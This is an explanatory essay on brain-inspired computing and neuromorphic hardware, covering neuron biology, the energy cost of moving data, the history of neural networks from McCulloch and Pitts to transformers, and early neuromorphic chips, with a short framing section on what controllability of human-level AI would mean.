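# Brain-inspired computing and neuromorphic hardware: can the brain's layout guide machine design, and could the result be controlled?

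## What a machine can copy from a brain

Brain-inspired computing uses principles that biologists have found in nervous systems to design machines and programs. Some engineers in the field build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells and the connections between them. Others write learning algorithms modelled on what the brain appears to do, and run them on whatever computer is available. The usual motive is to save energy, since a human brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Another is to match the brain's abilities, since it is the only working example of a system that can do everything a person can. This second motive has also drawn in people who study the risks of advanced AI. They ask whether a machine that copied enough of the brain would reach human-level ability, and whether anyone could control it if it did.

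### The parts of a brain

The brain's basic unit is the neuron. NINDS's *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US government's institute for neurology, divides the cell into a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals away. Incoming signals let positive ions into the cell, which raises its voltage. According to the Dana Foundation's *How Does the Brain Work* (2023), the neuron fires at about −55 millivolts, sending a brief electrical pulse (an action potential, or spike) down the axon. At the far end, the pulse releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap, the synapse, and attach to the dendrites of the next neuron. Excitatory synapses push that neuron towards firing, and inhibitory ones hold it back. A spike is all or nothing, so the signal depends on which neurons fire, how often and when.

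Synapses also strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use. This lasting change, called plasticity, is how a brain learns. Most of the brain's memory therefore sits in the same synapses that carry its signals, and neurons have no separate store to fetch it from. Neuromorphic engineers have copied this feature of the brain more than any other.

The cortex is the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain. Different patches do different work. One detects edges in what the eyes see, another responds to faces, and damage to a patch often causes a lasting deficit in the matching function. The philosopher Derek Shiller, who reviews this evidence in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026), grants that neuroscientists still argue over how neatly functions map onto places. Older and smaller structures lie beneath the cortex. The hippocampus indexes memories and sends them to the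 cortex for long-term storage, the basal ganglia start and coordinate movements, the hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem maintains breathing and the heartbeat. The cerebellum, at the back, fine-tunes movement.

Writers on the subject nearly always say that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses and uses 20 watts. All three figures are less precise than they appear.

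The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) uses that study's mean of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion to calculate a 95% interval for the true average of 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he found used the same technique on five elderly women and gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. The cortex holds about 16 billion of the brain's neurons, or 19%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though the three counts that review compares average 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum.

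The figure for synapses is a count of dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a figure of about 100 trillion spines for the cortex alone. That averages about 6,000 for each of its 16 billion neurons, though a single large cortical cell can form 30,000 synapses.

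Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, compared with 80 for the computer he was typing on. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy. In infants the share is closer to half, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that the cortex's grey matter uses roughly 3 watts, of which about 1.67 go to sending signals and only about 0.05 to computation. They also estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy. So the brain uses less power than a computer but far more than physics requires, and its largest use of energy, like a computer's, is communication.

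### What it costs to keep memory and processor apart

Nearly every computer follows the von Neumann architecture, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. A memory holds instructions and data, a separate processor does the arithmetic, and a shared channel connects the two. To add two numbers, the processor fetches the instruction, fetches the numbers, adds them and sends the result back. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the distance between memory and processor at millimetres to centimetres. That is long compared with the size of a transistor, and every trip takes time and energy.

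*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares the energy needed for arithmetic with the energy needed to move data. On a 7-nanometre chip, one 32-bit floating-point operation takes 1.31 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes about 1,300, a thousand times as much. The gap has widened because the energy needed for arithmetic fell to about a third between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations, while the energy needed for the fetch did not change. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives a far larger ratio, 64,000 to one, because it compares the same 1,300-picojoule fetch with a bare addition, which takes only 0.02 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in AI accelerators, reduces the energy of the fetch to between 250 and 450 picojoules.

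These ratios give the energy used by a single trip, and they exaggerate what a better layout could save, because processors keep recently used data in small caches on the chip and avoid most of the long trips. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020) collects studies that measured whole systems and found that data movement took 40% of the energy in scientific workloads, 35% in mobile ones and 62% in consumer ones. A machine that used no energy to move data would therefore have cut total energy use by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.6, which is worthwhile but far less than a thousandfold.

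Artificial neural networks are a hard case because they consist mostly of weights, the numbers that stand for the strengths of their connections, and each run must bring all of them to the processor. Graphics processors (GPUs), which apply one operation to thousands of numbers at once, reduce the problem by batching. As Shiller describes, one GPU can run dozens or hundreds of inputs through the same network together, so it can use each weight it fetches for many users' inputs. A drone with a single camera has no other users' inputs to batch with its own, which is one reason neuromorphic engineers often talk about drones and sensors and seldom about data centres.

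### Device, layout and learning method

Engineers can copy from the brain at three levels: the physical device, the layout, and the method of learning. Katti and colleagues argue that the full energy saving requires designing all three together, but in practice people mix them freely.

A machine can copy the brain at the device level by letting the physics of a component do what a digital chip would calculate step by step. A memristor, for example, is a component whose electrical conductance depends on its past activity and persists without power. Applying a voltage V across it produces a current G × V, where G is the conductance, so the memristor multiplies an input by a stored weight. When many memristors are joined to one wire, their currents add. A grid of them therefore computes Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ, the weighted sum central to neural networks, without fetching any weights, because the grid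 itself stores them. However, memristors are imprecise, since conductances vary from one component to the next and some drift over time. Their materials are also hard to fit into standard chip manufacturing.

Layout is how the parts are arranged and connected. A chip with a brain-like layout has many small cores, each with its own memory beside it, and the cores exchange short messages modelled on spikes. A core that receives no message does next to no work. This layout doesn't require exotic devices, and several of the best-known neuromorphic chips are entirely digital. The case for it is that energy use grows more slowly as the machine gets larger. Katti and colleagues estimate that the energy a conventional machine uses to move data rises roughly with the cube of its size N. Spreading the memory among the cores reduces this to N², and stacking memory in layers above the processors might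 bring it close to N^(3/2), provided that few units are active at once. Doubling the machine's size would then multiply the energy by eight in the first case, four in the second and a little under three in the third. They add that no existing design comes near the brain's power consumption per neuron.

The change of layout also increases what Shiller calls "enbrainment", a word he coined for the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware perform the main parts of an algorithm. A GPU core may compute one layer of a network, then another, then the first layer again for a different customer. A neuromorphic core that stores its own settings mostly keeps one job, as parts of a brain do. Shiller expects this difference to split the market, with flexible GPUs in data centres and dedicated chips in robots, because idle specialised hardware is expensive and AI designs still change quickly.

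The learning method is the rule by which connections change. As far as neuroscientists can tell, a synapse changes in response to signals that reach it locally, chiefly the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemicals released by other parts of the brain. Conventional AI training instead measures the error at the network's output and passes corrections back through every layer, a procedure called backpropagation. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, count local learning among the advantages of brain-inspired systems because it saves the energy that backpropagation uses. But most neuromorphic processors do not learn on the chip, as Katti and colleagues report, so they copy the brain's layout but not its learning method. Their users train a network on GPUs and load the finished weights, which keeps the chip simple and lets them use mature software.

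Hardware and algorithm therefore vary independently, and all four combinations exist or are under trial:

| | Algorithm close to the brain | Algorithm that owes little to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chip | Route-finding modelled on how ants navigate | Graph algorithms, scientific computing, early trials of language-model operations |
| GPU or other ordinary processor | Spiking networks during training; simulations of cortex | Today's large language models |

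An extreme example in the lower left cell is IBM's simulation of a cortex on the scale of a cat's, with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, on 147,456 ordinary processors. *AHaH Computing* puts its power use at 2.9 megawatts and estimates that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time on the same technology would take more than 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Those processors are long out of date, but the simulation did run, which shows that a brain-like algorithm doesn't need a brain-like chip.

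Language models do owe something to the brain, because their networks took their basic unit from the neuron, though they dropped most of the biology. Resembling the brain does not guarantee that a machine will work well. Kudithipudi and colleagues concede that conventional engineering could arrive at the same optimisations, but they bet that drawing on evolution's solutions will be quicker.

### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

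The word "neuromorphic" causes confusion because two groups use it for different things. Engineers use it to describe hardware. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) defines neuromorphic computing as hardware that mimics the brain's spikes and structure, and "neuromorphic AI" as the algorithms written for that hardware. Even among engineers, it is not always clear what counts as neuromorphic. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave IBM's NorthPole chip out of their tally of neuromorphic systems because neurons are not its basic computing units.

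Writers on AI safety use "neuromorphic AI" to mean an AI most of whose functions its makers have copied from the human brain, without necessarily understanding them any better than the copying required. This definition doesn't depend on the kind of chip, so such an AI could run entirely on GPUs, and a neuromorphic chip that filters the signal from a microphone doesn't qualify. "Brain-like AI" is a clearer name. A new chip that halves the energy per spike is useful to engineers, but it gives safety researchers almost no evidence about whether anyone has reproduced the brain's way of learning or its drives.

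### Three routes to human-level AI

Brain-like AI is one of three ways people might build a machine with roughly the intellectual range of a human. De novo AI does not aim to copy the brain. It includes large language models, although their design was distantly inspired by neurons. Brain-like AI copies important working principles of the brain, but not any particular person's brain. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning one person's brain and running a faithful model of it as software.

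The routes require different kinds of knowledge. An upload needs a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, and good models of how each type of cell behaves. In principle, it doesn't need a theory of how the whole brain thinks. Brain-like AI needs enough of that theory to choose which principles to copy, but far less detail. De novo AI needs neither the theory nor the detail. A partial brain emulation, which is a working model of one region or function, falls between these routes and could be a step towards an upload or a source of parts for a brain-like machine.

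A faithful upload would have a particular person's memories and values. A brain-like machine might learn as people do but have quite different goals, depending on which parts of the brain its makers copied. Partly for that reason, some safety writers have called it the least safe of the three.

### What control means

Whether any of these machines would be safe depends in part on controllability, which has five components:

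- setting goals: people can decide what the system works towards, beyond giving it instructions and hoping;
- inspecting: they can examine its internal state and find out what it is doing and why;
- correcting: they can change a faulty goal or belief later, without wrecking the rest and without resistance from the system;
- stopping: they can halt it, along with any copies, and it stays halted;
- knowing capability: they can find out what it is able to do before it does it.

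A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The company that runs a large language model can switch it off and print out all its weights without knowing what they mean. An examiner can get a fair idea of a person's abilities in an afternoon, but no one can directly edit a goal in that person's brain.

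## From 1943 to 2022: what artificial neural networks took from the brain

People who expect brain-like AI to succeed assume that copying the brain is a good way to find designs that work. Artificial neural networks provide the longest record for checking that assumption. Engineers borrowed some of the ideas behind them from biology, but at least one idea went from computing to neuroscience. Many of the resemblances people now cite were noticed only after the machine worked, so they are weak evidence of what guided the designers.

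### The artificial neuron and how it learns

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical switch. At each time step their model neuron counts its active excitatory inputs and fires if the count reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is two and "A or B" if the threshold is one. McCulloch and Pitts kept the all-or-nothing spike and the difference between excitation and inhibition, but left out nearly everything else. The historian Matthew Cobb, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, calls their framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. The simplified unit still turned out to be a very good component of artificial networks, though a modern network needs five to eight layers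 of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron, according to the same article.

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) points out that these first networks did not learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two brain cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. The perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting its connections, followed within a decade. Its inventor, Rosenblatt, wanted to explain brains at least as much as to build machines. *The Perceptron* (1958) begins by asking how organisms sense, store and use information, and it describes his invention as a "hypothetical nervous system".

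A perceptron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the standard version, each weight then changes by η(t − y)xᵢ, where t is the correct answer, y is the machine's answer and η sets the size of the step. If the answer was right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. Under Hebb's rule, by contrast, a synapse strengthens because two cells were active together, whether or not the outcome was correct. So the perceptron learns by changing connection strengths, as the brain does, but it must be given the correct answers to calculate its errors.

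A single layer of this kind cannot learn "A or B but not both", because no weighted sum separates those cases. Extra layers solve the problem but create another one, which is how to work out the share of the error that belongs to a weight deep inside the network. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made popular in 1986, does this with the chain rule of calculus. The error assigned to an inner unit j is

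δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

where aⱼ is the unit's summed input, f′ is the slope of its response at that point, and the sum runs over the units k that it feeds. Each incoming weight then changes in proportion to δⱼ and to the signal it carried.

The wⱼₖ in that formula is hard to reconcile with biology because the same weights carry signals forwards and errors backwards, whereas chemical synapses work mostly in one direction. A brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, and nobody has found one. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that fixed random backward connections can also train a network, so the brain might do something roughly equivalent, but that remains a conjecture. *Using brain inspired principles to unsupervisedly learn good representations* (2021) calls backpropagation's biological plausibility questionable and proposes a model in which each layer learns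 only from its neighbours. Backpropagation made deep networks practical, but it is among the parts of them that owe least to neuroscience. Engineers use it for almost everything, including, in modified form, training spiking networks.

### From the cat's visual cortex to the convolutional network

The best argument for copying the brain's layout starts with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats around 1960. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded most to a bar of light at one angle in one small place. Complex cells also preferred a particular angle but kept responding when the bar moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that a complex cell probably collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual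 System*).

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned that inference into a working model. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) placed a layer of "S-cells" before a layer of "C-cells". Each S-cell detects one feature in one small patch of the image, and each C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells, all tuned to the same feature, detects it. He stacked three of these pairs of layers, so that later cells covered more of the image and responded to more complicated shapes. After he repeatedly showed the network a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern activated one cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared in the image.

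Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", because some complex cells receive signals straight from the relay between eye and cortex. He kept it as a description of the main flow of information, and guessed that the same arrangement continued at higher stages that Hubel and Wiesel had not described.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept the alternating layers but trained them with backpropagation on labelled digits, most of them from American envelopes (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun and colleagues, 1998) reported that banks were using a convolutional system to read several million cheques a day. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, far outperformed its rivals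 in a competition to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The competition supplied over a million images.

The layout helps because it leaves the network fewer weights to learn, so the network needs fewer examples and is less likely to memorise the ones it has. If an image has 32 by 32 pixels and a layer has 32 by 32 units, there are 1,024 of each. Connecting every unit to every pixel takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. Connecting each unit only to a 5 by 5 patch, with padding at the edges, takes 1,024 × 25 = 25,600. If all the units use the same 25 weights, so that one small filter slides over the whole image, the layer needs only 25. Le Cun and colleagues' network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. In its first layer, each group of 576 units shared 26 weights (the 25 of the filter and one constant).

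The local patches come from biology and reduce the number of weights by a factor of 41. Weight sharing, which nobody has found in the cortex, reduces it by a further factor of 1,024. Two cortical cells that detect the same edge in different places each have their own synapses, and no known mechanism keeps those synapses equal. Fukushima's program shared weights by picking the most active S-cell and giving every other cell in its group the same changes. He admitted that it was not known whether real synapses behave this way.

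In Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021), Fukushima credits the regrowth of nerve fibres in fish with inspiring his shared connections. If a surgeon cuts the fibres between a fish's eye and its optic tectum, the part of the brain that receives them, they grow back in the right order, even when half the tectum is missing. But orderly regrowth is very different from hundreds of synapses having identical strengths. Le Cun and colleagues justified shared connections more simply, arguing that a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others.

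Even the local patches have a second possible origin. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace them to the perceptron in the early 1960s, at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Still, convolutional networks do descend from research on the cat's cortex, through the neocognitron, and LeCun (2010) classes them among "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures". The brain's influence later faded. Lindsay describes how designers since 2012 have varied the depth, connections and training of these networks to improve benchmark scores, with little interest in whether the result matches biology.

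### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, gave neuroscience one of its best-supported theories. The psychology of animal conditioning came first. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on models of it in the early 1980s, and in 1988 Sutton set out a general method called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. When it moves on to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates the error

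δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds a fraction of δ to V(s). The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program therefore does not have to wait for the final outcome, because it can correct each guess against the next, slightly better informed one.

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows, with γ = 1. At first every estimate is zero, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the light has a value of 1. Because nothing predicts the light, its arrival now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, while the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

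Wolfram Schultz had recorded nearly this pattern from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys. Early in training, the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Later they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped when it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. Other laboratories have since found evidence that this firing causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013), for example, used light to activate rats' dopamine cells when an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

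Dopamine cells also respond to other things, such as novelty and movement, so the formula doesn't cover everything they do. It also takes the reward r as given. What supplies r in a brain is a separate question, which is central to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of brain-like AI. Neuroscientists used an engineer's equation to interpret data they already had, so the influence in this case ran from engineering to neuroscience, the reverse of copying the brain.

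### Experience replay and attention

The evidence of borrowing is weaker for two other ideas. One is experience replay, in which a program stores its experiences and learns from them again in random order. This reduces the number of new trials it needs and keeps a run of similar moments from dominating what it learns. DeepMind used the method in its Atari-playing program and in 2015 called it biologically inspired, since the hippocampus of a resting rat reactivates patterns from earlier activity. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed experience replay in 1992 to make learning faster, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their well-known recordings of this reactivation in sleeping rats. The biology may have encouraged DeepMind to revive the method, but the method probably didn't originate there.

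Attention, the central operation in the transformers behind large language models, has even less claim to have come from the brain. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is and takes an average weighted by those scores. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a version in 2014 because translation programs were compressing each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) assert that transformer attention mirrors mechanisms in the cortex. Perhaps it does at some level of description, but that likeness would give no reason to think that anyone copied the cortex.

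### Do successful networks resemble brains?

Researchers can also test directly how closely a network resembles the brain. They show the same images to the network and to an animal, look for a weighted sum of the network's units that predicts how strongly a given neuron fires, and check the prediction on images they held back. In a 2014 study of macaques that Lindsay describes, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted neurons better. The last layer best predicted neurons in the highest visual area, and the layer before it best predicted those in the area below. The result was striking because nobody had trained the networks to match neurons.

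Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public ranking, Brain-Score, in 2018. A network's score combines how well it predicts the activity of neurons in the monkey's visual areas with how closely its errors match those of people and monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the 2012 competition, tended to score higher, but the link weakened above about 70% accuracy.

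Later work suggests that scale alone will not restore the link. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their behaviour continued to become more like that of primates, but their match to neural recordings levelled off.

The evidence for language is more mixed. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found in 2023 that language models' predictions of people's brain scans kept improving with the logarithm of model size, up to 30 billion parameters. But larger models also supply more features from which to build a prediction. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *From Language to Cognition* and found that size did not reliably predict how well a model matched the brain. They also found that the match followed a model's grasp of linguistic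 rules more closely than its knowledge or reasoning, which continued to improve during training. If that is right, comparing models with the brain's language areas would miss some of the ways the models are becoming more capable.

None of these scores can establish that a network and a brain use the same algorithm, since a weighted sum of thousands of units can fit a neuron's responses for many reasons. Behaviour gives some independent evidence that the two differ. Lindsay reports that noise and blur usually harm convolutional networks more than people, that the networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape, and that they behaved like biological vision about half the time in one set of tests drawn from the psychology of vision.

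In 2022 Whittington, Warren and Behrens found a more exact connection between transformers and the hippocampus. They showed that a transformer which learns its own code for position, updating it step by step, is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus and its neighbouring cortex. Some of the transformer's units developed firing patterns like those of the cells that track a rat's location. However, they compared a modified transformer with a theory of the hippocampus, and that theory could be wrong. Their work also came five years after the transformer, so it cannot have guided the original design, though it might help neuroscientists.

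### Neuroscience methods on a chip that people already understand

More ambitious brain-like AI would need principles that neuroscientists have not yet found. To test how well neuroscientists' methods work, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied them to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check the answers.

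An earlier project had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these transistors stopped only Donkey Kong when removed, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happens to depend on as it starts up. A similar result in a brain might be mistaken for the discovery of a region dedicated to Donkey Kong.

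The other methods did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen but had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which areas influence which others found some of the connections but missed the obvious influence of one component on the registers, the chip's small internal stores. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns picked up the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing. An engineer would recognise both, but neither explains how the processor carries out an instruction.

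The comparison is unfair to neuroscience in some ways, because Jonas and Kording used standard methods, watched the chip only while games were starting, and could not run simpler programs that isolate one operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains, which evolved and work very differently. In other ways the test was too easy, because the chip has one type of transistor, no randomness and a perfect wiring diagram. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain has the neat hierarchy of modules that makes a processor understandable.

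The most useful result for this subject may be that the wiring diagram was enough to run the chip but far from enough to explain it. An upload could be made without that explanation, but brain-like AI could not, and more data may not supply it. Hubel and Wiesel also measured which stimuli made single cells respond, and their data did help AI, but only by suggesting a structure. Fukushima and his successors found that the structure was useful by building it and testing what it could recognise.

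### The "bitter lesson" and the reply from NeuroAI

Much of this history fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation. He writes that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, building in researchers' knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. He allows that in vision, researchers kept convolution and certain kinds of invariance but dropped the rest.

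Even convolution proved optional. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, which has almost no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained on ImageNet alone, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. So the layout taken from visual cortex seems to substitute for data and to lose most of its value when data are plentiful. It would still be useful for a small robot, or for any task with few examples.

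Researchers in NeuroAI, who want neuroscience to inform AI design, reply that today's systems lack abilities that every animal has. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, points out that a large language model learns on only two time scales, first in a long and expensive training and then in use, while its weights stay fixed. Animals learn over seconds, hours and years. People also consolidate new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones, while attempts to make language models learn continually have tended to degrade what they had already learned. The report also calls for machines with bodies, layered control like that of the motor system, and an equivalent of the chemicals that adjust whole brain circuits at once.

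These gaps are real, but a list of things brains do better is weak evidence that copying brains is the best way to close them. Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one, but the same reasoning would have supported the conclusion that flying machines need feathers. Fellous and colleagues also acknowledge that language models, which they call biologically implausible, match or exceed people on a range of language tasks.

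The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as people's ideas about space or objects, and recommends building in methods that can discover such contents. A brain's learning rule would be such a method, so copying one that learned continually from little data and kept improving with more computation would be consistent with his advice. Nobody has yet found such a rule in the brain, and Jonas and Kording's experience with the processor is a reason to doubt that larger recordings alone will reveal one.

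## From 1989 to 2020: the first neuromorphic chips

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, started from the physics of the neuron, which AI researchers had left out when they adopted its arithmetic. In the 1980s he noticed that a transistor run at very low voltage behaves somewhat like the ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane, and around 1989 he coined "neuromorphic" for electronics based on this similarity.

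### Mead's analogue circuits

In both the transistor and the membrane, charged particles must cross an energy barrier. Heat gives most of them little energy and a few of them a lot, so the number that cross falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A voltage that lowers the barrier therefore increases the current exponentially, and in an ideal transistor at room temperature, each extra 58 millivolts multiplies it by ten. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead plots the curves for nerve membrane, synapse and transistor side by side, and they look alike. A single ion channel behaves in more complicated ways than an electron in a transistor, but Mead argues that this matters little because cells use channels in large populations.

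Exponentials are useful because eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. A circuit that adds two voltages can multiply two currents with a handful of transistors, whereas a digital chip uses each transistor only as a switch and needs a great many of them to multiply. Mead calculated that a microprocessor of 1990 used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation, a million times the energy needed to switch one transistor. He traced a factor of 100 to the wires, which absorb most of the charge, and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in each operation. Keeping data close to where the chip uses it could recover the factor of 100, even on a digital chip, but only analogue circuits could recover the factor of 10,000. Most of the large neuromorphic chips that came later were digital, so they could recover only the factor of 100.

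He also expected digital chips to improve by only another factor of 100, to about 10⁻⁹ joules per operation, before they reached physical limits. He was too pessimistic about arithmetic, which now takes about a thousandth of that energy. Only fetching numbers from memory outside the chip still takes as much, so his case has held up much better for moving data than for computing with it.

Mead's student Misha Mahowald built the best-known of these early circuits, the silicon retina. Each light sensor produces a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the brightness. A mesh of resistors connects each point to its six neighbours and computes a local average in which nearby points count most. The chip's output is the difference between each sensor's voltage and that average. Doubling the lighting raises every logarithm by the same amount and leaves the difference unchanged, so the chip responds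 to edges and contrast whether the room is bright or dim. Real retinas do much the same in their outer layers. Here a biological circuit clearly guided the hardware, and this worked because biologists already knew what the circuit computed.

### A neuron that leaks and fires

Most neuromorphic chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here V is the cell's voltage above its resting level, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. With a steady input, V(t) = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)), and the time to reach the threshold is

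t = τ ln[RI / (RI − θ)]

If τ = 20 milliseconds, RI = 20 millivolts and θ = 15 millivolts, the neuron fires after 20 × ln 4 ≈ 28 milliseconds, or about 36 times a second if it has no rest period between spikes. Doubling the input shortens the wait to 9.4 milliseconds and raises the rate to about 106 a second. If RI is below 15 millivolts, the leak keeps the voltage below the threshold and the neuron never fires. So the neuron doesn't respond to weak inputs, and its firing rate encodes the strength of stronger ones.

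In an analogue chip, a capacitor stores V and a comparator detects the threshold, so the circuit solves the equation by running. These circuits leave out the shape of a real spike, as Shankar and colleagues point out, and the manufacturing process sometimes fixes their time constants. A digital chip calculates the same thing in steps. It adds the weights of the spikes that arrived, subtracts the leak and checks whether the total has passed the threshold.

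### Sending a spike as an address

A neuron in the cortex has its own axon, with thousands of branches. A flat chip has no room for that many wires. Massimo Sivilotti and Mahowald got round the problem with address-event representation, in which neurons share one set of wires. When a neuron fires, the chip puts the neuron's number on the wires, the receiver acknowledges it, and the wires become free for the next spike. Numbering 256 neurons takes 8 wires, and a million takes 20. The message doesn't need to include the time, because it arrives almost at once. Neurons can share wires because electronics are so much faster than biology. A million neurons firing ten times a second produce ten million messages a second, which a chip can handle.

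Sending only spikes saves energy if there are few of them. Suppose a network has a million neurons and takes 100 time steps to recognise a still image. A conventional chip could send each neuron's output once, as an 8-bit number, in a fixed order that makes addresses unnecessary. A spiking chip sends a 20-bit address for each spike, so it sends less data only if the average neuron fires fewer than 0.4 times in the 100 steps, or less than once every 250 steps. Video suits spikes better, since a conventional network usually recomputes everything for each frame even if nothing has moved.

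A chip still uses a little energy when its neurons are silent. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes IBM's TrueNorth chip as having a clock that ticks a thousand times a second. At every tick, each core checks its inputs and applies the leak to its neurons. The usual on-chip memory also needs power to hold its contents.

### Four large systems

Between about 2010 and 2020, four groups built systems large enough to test whether any of this scaled.

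BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, stayed closest to Mead's analogue approach. Its analogue neurons cover an entire silicon wafer and run up to 10,000 times faster than real ones. At top speed, a day of biological learning would take about nine seconds. No two analogue components are identical, so when Schmitt and colleagues (2017) loaded a trained digit-recognition network onto a wafer, they had to continue training it there. They recorded the wafer's actual spikes and calculated corrections on an ordinary computer. After a few tens of rounds, the accuracy came close to that of the software version.

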